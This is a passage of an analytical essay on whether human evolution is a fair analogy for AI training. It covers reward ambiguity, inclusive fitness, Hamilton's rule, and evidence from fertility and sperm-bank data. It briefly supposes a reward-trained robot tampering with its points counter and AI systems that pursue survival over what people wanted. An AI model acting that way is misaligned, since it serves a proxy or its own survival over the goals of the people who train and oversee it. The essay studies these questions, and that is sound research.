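Even unlimited data may leave the reward uncertain. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward function leave an expert's behaviour, or a set of preferences, unchanged. Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best. Neither does adding a reward for each step a robot takes towards the crate and an equal penalty for each step back, with a small correction if later rewards count for less.

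Many of these differences are harmless, since the rewards lead to the same actions. The dangerous ones concern events that could not occur in training. Skalse and colleagues point out that the reward for an impossible event can take any value without affecting behaviour. Suppose the tomato robot's points counter is behind a locked door throughout training. A reward that gives nothing for tampering with the counter fits the training record as well as one that gives a million points for it. If someone later leaves the door open, the two rewards lead to different actions.

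Turner raised a version of this problem for evolution in a comment on Soares's October 2022 post. Soares had asked whether parents would stop loving children who gave up their genomes for silicon. Turner asked whether inclusive genetic fitness has to involve genomes, or could cover "information patterns" written in nucleotides or in binary. Our ancestors' history fits both readings, because they could not copy the pattern without copying the DNA. On the second reading, parents who love their silicon children might not have departed from the objective.

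The same difficulty affects item 16. A designer can write a loss formula exactly, but the formula takes an output and a label, and in new conditions there may be no label. We have to decide what the loss means in those conditions before we can say whether an AI "continues to pursue that exact loss". For the robot, it could mean the number in the counter, the ripe tomatoes the number was meant to count, or the grower's approval. An AI that pursued one of these would count as pursuing the loss on one reading but not on another.

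### Probes, interventions and shifted conditions

Researchers often begin with a probe, a small model trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025), for example, reports that a reward model trained on a language model's hidden states transfers well across subjects. A successful probe shows that the states carry information about reward, but the network may not use that information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that, under a mild assumption, a network's representations of a sentence contain exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence itself does. By the same reasoning, if a grader can tell from the text that an answer is correct, a strong enough probe may be able to tell from the activations.

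*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) sets a higher standard. Under it, an internal state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that holds up under small changes in conditions, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it does not represent the ink to a person using it to find a street. Yetman's account covers representations of how things are, not how they should be. A model could therefore meet all four conditions for reward and still treat reward as a fact about its situation, like the student who knows the marking scheme and ignores it.

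Testing whether an internal state has a causal role means changing it and measuring the effect. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a problem correctly. The probes needed fewer than 1% of the numbers in a hidden state, which the paper calls "value neurons". In one model, setting the top 1% of these to zero in a single layer cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to 20.3%, averaged over the four layers tested. Zeroing the same number at random left accuracy at 74.6%. Tests on other tasks, using one of those layers, showed large damage to reasoning but little to recalling facts.

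This is better evidence than a probe alone, but it does not show that the model chooses its steps by their expected reward. Removing neurons can impair a model for many reasons, and Xu and colleagues caution that the ones they removed may overlap with neurons that simply have large activations. A more telling experiment would be to raise or lower the estimate and check whether the model responds sensibly, for instance by abandoning a good method when the estimate falls. Even a positive result would not show what the model's goal is, because an estimate of success is useful for solving the problem whether the goal is the reward or the answer.

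Behaviour under distribution shift can distinguish objectives that coincided during training. Turner's definition already contains such a test, which offers the agent reward without the task, and the task without reward. If the tomato robot leaves the fruit and goes to the counter, that one choice is weak evidence that it is pursuing points, because a robot that liked flashing lights might do the same.

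The tests are more informative together. Suppose researchers find a state inside the robot that tracks the points it expects from each action, and alter it so that the robot expects more points for an empty crate than for a full one. If the robot stops picking, it was using the expected points to choose, but if it keeps picking, it may know about the points without using them to decide. To learn whether it values points for their own sake, the researchers would then have to remove whatever else the points bring, as the university did when it offered the student an unconditional place.

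## Whether natural selection had one exact objective

Researchers who test the tomato robot know what earns a point because somebody wrote the program that awards points. Natural selection had no such program, yet Yudkowsky describes the human case as optimization on "a very exact, very simple loss function", and step 1 of the argument depends on that description. If selection had no single objective, people had no definite objective to miss, and their history is weaker evidence about what happens when a designer trains a network on a fixed formula.

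### Hamilton's rule

Biologists divide inclusive fitness into direct fitness, which comes from an individual's own offspring, and indirect fitness, which comes from the extra offspring its relatives have because of its help. Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, starts with the number of adult offspring an individual produces and excludes the effects of help or harm from others. He then adds the individual's effects on the number of offspring its neighbours produce, each multiplied by relatedness, r.

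The subtraction prevents double counting. If a woman's help allows her sister to raise one more child, that child adds half a unit to the helper's inclusive fitness and nothing to the sister's. Counting the child for both women would overstate the benefit of helping.

Hamilton's rule follows from this. If an act costs the actor c offspring and gives a relative b extra offspring, selection favours the act when

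rb > c.

Suppose a woman spends years helping her sister and ends up with one child fewer, while the sister has three more. Then rb is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the one child she gave up, so gene variants that incline people to help in this way will spread. If she did the same for a first cousin, rb would be 3/8, and those variants would become rarer. In Hamilton's model, nobody would die to save any one other person, but everybody would die to save more than two brothers, four half-brothers or eight first cousins.

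Hamilton expected organisms to evolve until each one "appears to be attempting to maximize its inclusive fitness". In the companion paper, *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, he writes that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to their relatedness (r). Both phrases describe how organisms appear to behave. In Hamilton's model, genes fix that behaviour, and an insect can behave as Hamilton's rule predicts without any internal state that represents r. So even the strongest claim biologists make about maximizing fitness is a claim about implicit encoding.

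### Whether selection maximizes inclusive fitness

Hamilton proved that average inclusive fitness always rises in his model when individuals only help their neighbours. For cases where individuals can also harm their neighbours, he could show only that each generation's change is roughly in a direction that increases average inclusive fitness, and that it may overshoot. The model assumes random mating, slow selection and organisms that reproduce once.

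Biologists have argued ever since about how much of this holds in more realistic conditions. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, Birch (2015) describes a rift between ecologists, who routinely assume that organisms act as if they were maximizing their fitness, and population geneticists, most of whom doubt that anyone can justify the assumption. They disagree partly because "maximize" has several meanings. A claim about maximization can concern the average fitness of a population or what each organism seems to be trying to do. It can also concern either the state in which evolution stops or the direction in which it moves.

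The claims about averages fail in fairly ordinary models. In 1964 the geneticist Patrick Moran built one in which two places in the genome affect fitness and selection lowers average fitness. A child inherits a new combination of genes, so a variant that helped the parent can harm the child. Selection depends only on how a variant's present carriers are doing, not on the combinations it will later appear in.

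Grafen (2006), in *Optimization of inclusive fitness*, defends the claim about individuals by connecting the equations for changing gene frequencies with the mathematics of choosing a best action. He derives that selection always shifts gene frequencies toward higher inclusive fitness, and that if no feasible mutation could spread in a population, all its members act in ways that maximize their inclusive fitness. Both results assume that the effects of different acts on an individual's offspring add up, and that the payoff of a behaviour does not depend on how common it is.

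Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, and Cédric Paternotte doubt that these results support what ecologists assume. Their 2014 paper, *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, discusses cases in which the fittest individuals carry two different variants of a gene. A familiar example is sickle-cell disease, where one copy of the sickle-cell variant protects people against malaria but two copies make them seriously ill. Two parents with one copy each pass the best combination to only about half of their children, so selection never makes it universal. Grafen's result about equilibrium remains true in such a case only because some conceivable mutation could still spread, which means the result's condition isn't met. His results would hold even in a world full of such obstacles, where organisms were badly designed. Okasha and Paternotte therefore think that support for ecologists'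 assumption has to come from successful research, not from Grafen's proofs.

There is also some doubt about what the objective is. Suppose two hunters kill an animal that neither could have killed alone, and the meat allows each to raise another child. Hamilton's definition requires us to say which children each hunter caused, and there is no obvious answer. Levin and Grafen concede in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* (2019) that in such cases "it is no longer even clear how to define inclusive fitness". They still defend the concept as a working tool, partly because an organism can control the help it gives but not the help it receives. They adopt a compromise from *The inclusive fitness controversy* (Birch, 2017), which argues that the assumptions behind the concept are probably never exactly true of real populations, but are nearly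 true when selection is weak.

The dispute continues. A group led by Lutz Fromhage wants to replace Hamilton's quantity with "folk inclusive fitness", which also counts the offspring an individual has because of others' help. In November 2026, Wild and West replied in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that this counts some offspring twice. Suppose a variant causes each carrier to have two fewer offspring and its full siblings to have three more in total. By Hamilton's rule it should die out, because half of three is less than two. The folk measure adds half of the three for the help a carrier gets from its siblings and half for the help it gives them. That makes three, which is more than two, so the variant appears to be favored. Fromhage's group has proposed a correction based on what would have happened if the actor alone had behaved differently. Wild and West answer that the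 correction is a second error that merely cancels the first and restores Hamilton's predictions. The hunters would split the joint benefit equally, at least when selection is weak.

Genes within one body are inherited in different ways. Mitochondrial genes pass only from mothers to children, so sons do not pass them on, while genes on the Y chromosome pass only from fathers to sons. Grafen's results apply separately to each set of genes with a shared pattern of inheritance, and an organism's behaviour reflects the combined effect of selection on all of them.

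"Very exact" is therefore too strong, but these complications do not help critics of Yudkowsky much. Uncertainty about how to divide the benefits of a joint hunt does not explain why a couple decide against a third child, and each of the rival formulas counts another healthy child as a gain if the rest of the family loses nothing. The complications do weaken the word "even" in Yudkowsky's sentence. He presents people as a case in which optimization failed to instil its objective even though the objective was exact. The objective was in fact a good approximation that fails in some cases, whereas a training program computes the log loss of every photograph to many decimal places.

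### Sotala's moths

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala objects that selection acts on traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so. This objection would apply even if biologists agreed on a definition of fitness.

He imagines breeding peppered moths and liking light ones. One gene affects their colour, and it has two variants, or alleles, one light and one dark. Each of his 100 moths carries two alleles, and 60% of all these alleles are light. He lets all the moths with two light alleles breed, along with three quarters of the mixed moths and half of those with two dark alleles, since some of these look light enough to him. Each breeding moth then contributes 100 eggs or sperm, each with one allele.

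| Moth's alleles | Moths | Allowed to breed | Light alleles passed on | Dark alleles passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two light | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele now makes up 5,400 of the 8,000 alleles, or 67.5%. The original moths had 120 light alleles and 80 dark ones, so each light allele left an average of 5,400/120 = 45 copies, and each dark allele left 2,600/80 = 32.5. These averages are the alleles' fitnesses.

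Sotala finds it strange to say that he was optimizing the moths for fitness. He wanted light moths, and the gap between 45 and 32.5 reflects how strongly he favoured them. If he had preferred dark moths, the same arithmetic would have given the dark allele the higher number, because whatever a breeder selects has the highest fitness by definition.

The equations stay the same if birds remove the moths instead. In England, light moths used to be better hidden from birds, until factories blackened the cities and gave dark moths the advantage. When the air became cleaner, light moths became the more common kind again. Sotala describes this as selection for light wings, then for dark wings, then for light wings. He thinks we never had reason to expect minds that want fitness, only minds that want the particular things under selection, such as surviving children. He adds that a designer who trains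 a network to classify pictures does not keep changing the criterion, so if the analogy holds, the network should be more likely than people were to keep doing what it was trained to do.

The commenter who debated the weak and strong versions with him replied that the moths' colours are not "drawn from a hat". A breeder could draw "light" or "dark" from a hat and then ensure that moths of that colour survive. In the wild, the soot comes first, and the colour changes because it affects survival and reproduction. The commenter therefore thinks survival and reproduction describe what selection optimizes better than a colour that keeps switching does.

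Sotala offers a more abstract description, in which selection gave the moths a colour that fits their surroundings. This is a step towards the commenter's view. Selection can be described as favouring dark wings, wings that match the bark, wings that birds overlook, or wings whose owners leave more offspring. During the sooty years these descriptions picked out the same moths, and reward functions are ambiguous in the same way. If the trees turn pale, selection stops favouring dark wings but still favours wings that match the bark. If the birds die out, it stops favouring matching wings too. Only the last description remains true throughout, so the commenter seems to be right that all the episodes have reproduction in common.

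But this doesn't give selection an aim like a breeder's. If Sotala's moths started to look light only under his lamp, he would notice and buy a different lamp, because he has lightness in mind and can check the results against it. Natural selection involves no such check. A variant spreads or fails according to what it does in present conditions, and the moth inherits a wing colour without the reason it was useful. Fitness is a real regularity in what spreads, but very little of it is represented in the resulting organisms. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept this, since their squirrel inherits an urge to hoard without the reason for hoarding. But it would then be harder for them to maintain that people missed a target that anything in the process was steering them towards.

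### When selection lowers fitness

It would still make sense to say that selection optimizes average fitness if average fitness at least rose over time. Sotala takes two counterexamples to the idea that it does rise from a textbook by Douglas Futuyma and Mark Kirkpatrick. In both, the benefit of a trait depends on how common the trait is.

The first begins with a population of bushes, some of which evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bush produces 100 fruits a year in full sun and 20 in shade. A tree among bushes produces 130 because it takes some of their light and water. A tree among other trees produces only 60, because it no longer gets extra light but still has to maintain its trunk. The first tree produces more fruit than the bushes, so trees spread. Once trees are everywhere, a shaded bush produces 20 fruits to a tree's 60, so trees stay.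 Selection has favoured the more fruitful plant at every stage, but the average has fallen from 100 fruits to 60.

The second involves bacteria that make a toxin and an antidote to it. Making both is an advantage while other bacteria are vulnerable to the toxin. Once those have died, making the toxin wastes energy, and bacteria that make only the antidote take over. Then making the antidote wastes energy too. When hardly any bacteria still make it, the toxin is useful again and the cycle restarts.

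Sotala and the commenter disagreed about whether AI training is like this. The commenter gave the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, which might learn a trick that beats weak opponents and drop it once they learn to defend against it. Sotala answered that AlphaGo is always rewarded for winning, whereas the bacteria are like a program rewarded first for winning and then for losing. This seems to treat making the toxin as what is rewarded, when it is a move that works against some opponents and fails against others. Bacteria that leave more descendants become more common at every point in the cycle. The trees support Sotala's view better, because a training program that adjusts a network on a fixed set of photographs pushes the average loss down, but nothing in natural selection has to push average fitness up.

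### The success of the species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell judges the human case by its result, which he thinks both sides of this discussion have neglected. He measures that result roughly by the number of copies of the genes that define humans. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humans above 10,000, and he calls them an example of alignment success.

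Extinction scores 0 on this scale, and Cannell chose the scale with that in mind. People who fear AI expect humanity to build it for human purposes and end up with an outcome worth nothing by human standards. The equivalent in evolution would be a species that becomes intelligent, loses interest in reproducing and dies out. Humans have not done this. If this kind of failure were common, Cannell would expect archaeologists to have found signs of it in other species, such as the ruins of elephant cities, but they have found none.

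Cannell accuses Soares of the "naive engineer fallacy", which is criticizing one detail of a design while ignoring how well the design performs. He thinks a brain that made every decision about eating and reproducing by calculating fitness would probably have failed. Selection instead produced overlapping drives, each of which can fail in many individuals without much effect on the species.

Katja Grace, another writer on AI risk, made a broader argument in 2024. She thinks of natural selection as favouring whatever tends to exist, including genes, ideas, tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. People are not spreading their genes especially well, given their wealth, but humanity has a fair chance of lasting a very long time and perhaps settling other galaxies, which very few things could do. So Grace finds humans surprisingly well aligned with selection in this wide sense, though she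 also sees a large risk that they will destroy themselves first.

Some of Grace's readers replied that staying alive is useful for almost any goal. A clever species that cared only about music would also try to survive, because it would have to be alive to play. If AI follows the human pattern, we should expect AI systems that are good at surviving, but not necessarily at doing what people wanted them to do.

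The main reply to both arguments, made by TekhneMakre in a comment on Cannell's essay, is that selection raises a gene's relative frequency (its share of the gene pool) and does not search for large totals. TekhneMakre imagines a species with two unusual genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than non-carriers, but every copy of the gene makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than non-carriers, but every copy makes the whole species reproduce slightly more.

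Suppose A gives its carriers 5% more offspring than non-carriers at any given time, but lowers everyone's output as it spreads, by 20% once the whole species carries it. Carriers are ahead of their neighbours at every stage, so A spreads to everyone, and each individual then has 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 times as many offspring as before. B has the percentages reversed. If everyone carried it, each individual would have 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times as many offspring, but its carriers are always behind their neighbours, so it disappears. Selection therefore favours the gene that lowers the total, even if that gene eventually drives the species to extinction. The trees' trunks spread in the same way.

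TekhneMakre grants that, as an exception, selection comes closer to favouring higher totals while a species has room to grow. But the species soon fills its niche, and the competition for shares resumes.

Cannell answered that species and local groups compete too, so a gene like A that becomes too successful can destroy its group and itself, and that organisms have defences against genes that copy themselves at the body's expense. TekhneMakre replied that nearly all of selection's power comes from competition between genes within a population. Another objection was that a gene that cuts a species from a million individuals to ten while spreading to all ten would have the highest possible relative frequency, yet most people would call that a failure. This shows that relative frequency is an odd thing to want, but not that selection favours something else, since gene A would still spread.

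Relative frequency causes a further problem for Cannell's score. At any place in the genome, the shares of the competing variants add up to 100%, whether there are ten thousand people or eight billion. Only differences between members of a species count on this measure, so the species as a whole can neither gain nor lose. Grafen argues similarly that, in the simpler case without social effects, individuals maximize fitness relative to the population's average, so it makes no sense to say that selection maximizes the average. The measure closest to what selection does therefore can't be used to score humanity as a whole, although Cannell insists that humans do well on any reasonable measure. TekhneMakre also complained that Cannell was choosing the objective after seeing the result, which would let us count any search as a success by calling whatever extreme outcome it produced its objective.

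Even if gene count were the right measure, a high score would not show that an organism represents it. One commenter preferred to compare species by total body mass, and noted that cattle are ahead of humans on this measure because people breed them for food. Cattle have no concept of fitness, and their score could collapse within a few decades if people stopped eating beef. A score taken at one time measures how well an organism's traits have suited the conditions so far. It does not show whether the organism acts on a representation of the objective, or whether it would still serve the objective in other conditions.

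Cannell could accept all of this about representation, because he cares only about the outcome, like the owner of the robot with good habits. His argument misses the point of item 16, where Yudkowsky denies that training instils an objective, because Cannell largely agrees with that. It is a better answer to the further claim that missing the objective leads to catastrophe. In the only case Yudkowsky accepts as evidence, humans did not pursue the objective exactly, yet they were still enormously successful on Cannell's measure.

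It is unclear how reassuring this should be. Cannell concedes that no one could observe their own species after its intelligence had driven it extinct, so he relies on the fact that we have found no ruins of earlier intelligent species. Another commenter pointed out that there could be no ruins because intelligence like ours almost never evolves. In that case, humans are the only trial on record, and we could observe the outcome only if we had survived so far.

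Cannell's score also applies to a population. He says it is irrelevant whether individual people are aligned, and for a species he is right, because the population can still grow when millions of people have no children and others have six. A world with many AIs, each imperfect in its own way, might have some of the same protection, but a single AI in control of everything would not, because no other AI could compensate if it turned out to resemble the people who want no children.

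## Whether people pursue inclusive fitness

Cannell can ignore individuals because he scores the whole species, but step 2 of the argument is that individual humans do not represent inclusive fitness and pursue it. To check this, it helps to imagine someone who does.

Anders is 30, has a steady job and a sister, and wants nothing except inclusive fitness. He counts each child of his own as 1/2, and each extra niece or nephew made possible by his help as 1/4. He stops having children when one more would lose him more descendants, through neglect of the others, than it would add. Mace points out in *When not to have another baby* that a creature that bred at the greatest possible rate would not succeed in the real world. Anders values his salary, his sleep and his record collection only as means to inclusive fitness. When he finds a way of getting descendants that takes fewer resources, he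 switches to it.

That last habit sets Anders apart the most. For most of human history, hunger, lust and affection for children led people to do roughly what they would have done if they had calculated how to increase their fitness. When a new option appears, drives and calculation can lead to different acts, because nobody has evolved a drive towards that option.

### A dispute among evolutionary anthropologists

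Researchers on human behaviour argued about a version of this question in the 1980s. Darwinian anthropologists such as Richard Alexander, William Irons and Paul Turke expected people to behave in ways that tend to maximize their fitness, and researchers in this tradition often tested the idea by counting offspring. *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) discusses a study by Crook and Crook of Tibetan polyandry, in which one woman marries several men. The Crooks compared the reproductive success of polyandrous and other Tibetans, and concluded that polyandry increased fitness in some of the conditions Tibetans had faced.

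Tibetan husbands need not have been calculating gene copies. In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms*, Alexander suggests that people may seek status, which goes with power, and so with wealth and the means to raise children. They may "vehemently" deny that reproduction is their goal. He also thinks the human mind evolved mainly to deal with other people, so its surroundings have changed less since the Pleistocene than many assume.

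Donald Symons, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, early evolutionary psychologists, thought that counting offspring was a poor way to study the mind. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, argue that selection built our psychological mechanisms in the past and without foresight, so behaviour serves fitness today only as far as present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to those mechanisms. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, write that organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", a phrase Yudkowsky later used for the title of an essay. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* gives an example: if taste adjusted to serve fitness, a person getting too many calories and too few vitamins would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

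Symons also argues that no brain could run on a general rule of maximizing offspring. Using an analogy from Turke, he compares such a brain to a chess program whose only rule is "win". This is a good argument against a brain with nothing else in it, but not against Anders, who could have all the usual machinery for seeing, planning and making friends, and use it for one purpose.

Smoking among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, shows more clearly how the two camps differ. Tobacco and cannabis were recent arrivals there, and about half the men and a third of the women smoked. The anthropologist Robert Bailey knew Efe who would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back to get a 12-hour supply. Men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men tended to have less success in getting wives. According to Symons, a Darwinian anthropologist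 would typically look for some hidden benefit of smoking. Symons sees no need for one, since a new drug can act on a brain that evolved before people had it, without benefiting the person who takes it.

Alexander replied that nobody can observe a psychological mechanism directly, so researchers have to begin with behaviour and some idea of what it achieves. He also complained that Symons had demanded mechanisms without describing one. He is right about method, but this doesn't support the view that people pursue fitness. Neither camp thought that people usually have inclusive fitness in mind when they choose. They disagreed about whether behaviour still serves fitness anyway, which researchers can partly test by counting offspring.

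### Small families in Uppsala

In 1986 Daniel Vining challenged Darwinian anthropologists by observing that high-status families in modern societies were not using their greater resources to have more children (summarized in Liu and Lummaa 2013). Symons adds that most people knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They know this because some couples with ordinary incomes have very large families, yet few people want to copy them.

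Someone who thinks people maximize fitness can reply that parents who have only two children can give each one more schooling and money, which might lead to more great-grandchildren. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* (Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa, 2008) found evidence of a trade-off between the number of children people had and how well those children went on to reproduce, among Finns in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. But many of the early studies of such trade-offs in modern societies were purely theoretical, according to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*.

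Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the reply in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They studied 13,672 people born at Uppsala University Hospital in Sweden between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their biological descendants to the end of 2009. They also had records of the size and social class of the families these people grew up in.

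Small families brought social and economic success. People from families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. They were also more likely to go to university, and they earned more. The advantage shrank over time but was still present among their grandchildren. But it did not lead to more descendants. The children and grandchildren of people from small families were no more likely to survive to 16 or to marry, and they had no more children of their own.

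To measure long-run success, Goodman and colleagues estimated how many more children each living descendant could expect, multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the original person, and added up the results. Suppose a woman has a daughter of 60, who will have no more children, and two grandchildren who can each expect 1.2 more. The daughter adds nothing, and each grandchild adds 1/4 × 1.2 = 0.3, so the woman's score is 0.6.

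The score rose in almost a straight line with the number of children, with no sign of levelling off even in the largest families. If two children were the best number, the score would have peaked at about two. The number of children alone accounted for 71% of the variation in the score. The people in the study had 1.7 children on average.

This is strong observational evidence against the idea that small families are a long-run strategy. But couples with six children may have been healthier than couples with one, and nobody knows how the one-child couples would have fared with five more. Sweden's welfare state may also have protected children in large families. The score leaves out nieces and nephews, who count towards inclusive fitness. However, a person would need two extra nieces or nephews to make up for each child forgone, and few people can have had that many when nearly everyone's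 siblings were having small families too.

The results fit an explanation by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan. He proposes that people evolved to strive for wealth and status and to balance the number of their children against these goals, because wealth and status used to predict how many children would survive and reproduce. In a modern economy nearly every child survives, but parents can always spend more on a child's prospects. On this account, people still pursue wealth and status as proxies for fitness, even though the connection has weakened or reversed.

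Anders might also have stopped at two if he believed that two well-educated children would leave more descendants than five. In that case, he would want to know whether he was right, and the Uppsala figures would change his plans. But few parents of two seem likely to read those figures and decide to have a third.

### The sperm-bank test

Sperm banks are a simpler test because other people raise the children. A donor's biological child adds 1/2 to his inclusive fitness even if he never meets it, so Anders would pay a bank to take his sperm. In reality, banks pay donors; Cryos International, which operates in Denmark and the United States, paid about €65 to €70 for each usable donation in 2018 and 2019. A commenter on Soares's October 2022 post called such payments a blatant and nearly universal sign that people do not maximize fitness.

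Another reader, who had looked into sperm donation, was less sure. This reader wrote that sperm banks accept only 1 to 10% of applicants and that customers then pass over many of the accepted donors. Donors also have to abstain from sex between regular donations, which makes it harder to find a partner. The reader still considered sperm banks evidence against fitness maximizing, but not decisive evidence.

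Figures from Cryos fit the reader's range. Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, who all work for the company or advise it, followed everyone who applied to Cryos in 2018 and 2019 (*An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men*, 2023). The bank accepted 6.53% of applicants in Denmark and 1.03% in the United States. An earlier study at a clinic in Newcastle found a similar rate, 3.63%. A Chinese study found 23.38%, but it counted only men who had already met the basic requirements. Counting the Cryos applicants in roughly the same way raises the bank's rate only to 7.40%, so most of the difference must have some other cause.

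The reasons for failure matter more than the overall rate:

| Outcome at Cryos | Men | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew, stopped responding or missed an appointment | 6,431 | 54.9% |
| Failed on health, genetic or infection checks | 2,039 | 17.4% |
| Failed the first questionnaire | 1,372 | 11.7% |
| Had too few moving sperm after thawing | 1,312 | 11.2% |
| Stayed on a waiting list | 114 | 1.0% |
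| Became donors with usable samples | 444 | 3.8% |

More than half the applicants dropped out, which Anders would not do. If the men who left at each stage would have passed it as often as the men who stayed, multiplying the pass rates for the six stages gives a persistent applicant about a 14% chance of passing all six. The true figure may be lower, because some men probably left when they saw the questions on the medical questionnaire.

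Applying to be a donor is still worthwhile for Anders with a one-in-seven chance of acceptance. If an accepted donor fathered ten children, to pick a round number, an application would lead to about 1.4 children on average, in exchange for some paperwork, some tests and a period of regular visits. By comparison, the Uppsala cohort averaged 1.7 children in a lifetime.

A low acceptance rate also cannot explain why so few men apply. Pacey and colleagues cite an estimate that Britain needs at least 400 new donors a year. Even if banks accepted only 4% of applicants, 10,000 applications would be enough, and Britain has many millions of men of suitable age. BioNews' *Just four percent of sperm donor applicants become donors* reports that demand exceeds supply and that half of the donor sperm used in Britain comes from abroad. Paul, Harbottle and Stewart's *How good are we at recruiting sperm donors*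 found that the number of applicants at the Newcastle clinic had been falling. Cryos lets its donors limit how many children may come from their sperm, an option Anders would have no reason to use.

So the test still works, but in a weaker form. A man who never donates sperm has probably not given up dozens of descendants, since the bank would most likely have rejected him. But he has ignored a chance of having some with little effort, as have nearly all other men. We would expect this of adaptation-executers, who have drives towards sex and perhaps towards babies but none towards donating sperm.

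### Contraception and infanticide

Contraception is Yudkowsky's main example of people failing to maximize their inclusive fitness, and birth rates have fallen. In *World Population Prospects 2024*, the United Nations put the global average at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of all countries were below 2.1, roughly the level at which a population replaces itself. South Korea's statistics office reported a rate of 0.75 for 2024.

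Modern contraceptives cannot be the whole cause of the fall in fertility. According to *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, the fall from more than five children per mother to fewer than three began in most of Europe in the later nineteenth century, long before the pill. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists contraception as part of one evolutionary hypothesis among several, alongside Kaplan's. Yudkowsky could accept this, because his argument requires only some change in conditions, and growing wealth or new kinds of work would also count.

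Sotala's objection in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* is harder to answer. He argues that people have always limited their families, by infanticide or neglect if they had no other way, so sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children. He quotes *The Anthropology of Childhood* on the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia. In fieldwork that Bugos and McCarthy published in 1984, 54 of 141 births, or 38%, ended in infanticide. Ayoreo women often had several brief affairs before settling with a partner, and mothers often buried the babies from these affairs soon after birth. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed each family only three children.

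Sotala thinks economic conditions explain much of this. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp and feed them well into their teens, while farmers can soon put theirs to work and want more of them. He infers that selection gave people a way of weighing children against other things, and that they still use it today. He also mentions the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to the habits of foragers. In a 2022 survey that Sotala cites, 78% of respondents had children or wanted them.

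The commenter who had argued with Sotala about moths agreed that infanticide is old, but wrote that ancestral people also had taboos against it and that even foragers probably have enough children to replace themselves. The same drives now produce fewer and fewer children. Sotala answered that low birth rates are recent and may not last.

The Ayoreo figures show that people limited their families without modern contraception, but not that doing so always reduced fitness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forager has a newborn and a toddler and cannot carry both. If she gives up the newborn, the toddler has an 80% chance of growing up. If she keeps both, the toddler's chance is 30% and the newborn's is 40%, so she has an average of 0.7 surviving children instead of 0.8. According to *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, !Kung mothers in the Kalahari carry their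 children for longer where there are many predators, and so conceive again later. The Ayoreo killings could have increased the number of surviving children, but whether they did is unknown.

In Uppsala, people who had fewer children also had fewer descendants. Sotala is probably right that the motives are old, and Yudkowsky is right that they now often work against fitness. These claims are compatible if people are adaptation-executers. Sotala's evidence contradicts the impression that people once consistently pursued fitness and then suddenly stopped caring about it because of new technology.

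### Soares's two offers

Soares defended step 2 with imaginary choices. In the first, a surgeon offers to remove your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery and install a module that does the same job by farsighted reasoning. If you used to settle in valleys because they looked lovely, you would now settle there because you had worked out that they were safe and full of food. If losing your taste for art would put off potential partners, the surgeon makes you more attractive to compensate. In the second, someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to build a thing that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms can.

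Anders accepts both, but Soares expects almost everyone else to refuse. Soares adds that he would happily let someone kill him and use his atoms to carry out his own values as well as possible, partly because he would expect to be brought back before long. So at least his own refusal of the second offer does not come only from a fear of dying.

Some commenters thought these answers were nearly worthless as evidence. People distrust a man who would trade music for grandchildren, so someone who did pursue fitness would have good reason to say he would refuse the trade. He might also believe what he said, since it is easier to deceive others after deceiving oneself. Self-deception would also undermine any appeal Soares's defenders could make to honest introspection, because readers who hide their motives from themselves would not find them by introspecting.

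The strength of a refusal as evidence depends on how much more likely it is from an ordinary person than from a secret fitness-pursuer. Suppose that 98% of ordinary people and 80% of fitness-pursuers would refuse. A refusal then multiplies the odds that someone is ordinary by 0.98/0.80, or about 1.2. Suppose also that, among men who could apply to a sperm bank, 99% of ordinary men and 20% of fitness-pursuers never do. Not applying then multiplies the odds that a man is ordinary by about 5. These percentages are guesses, but a fitness-pursuer loses possible descendants by staying away from a real clinic and nothing by turning down an imaginary surgeon.

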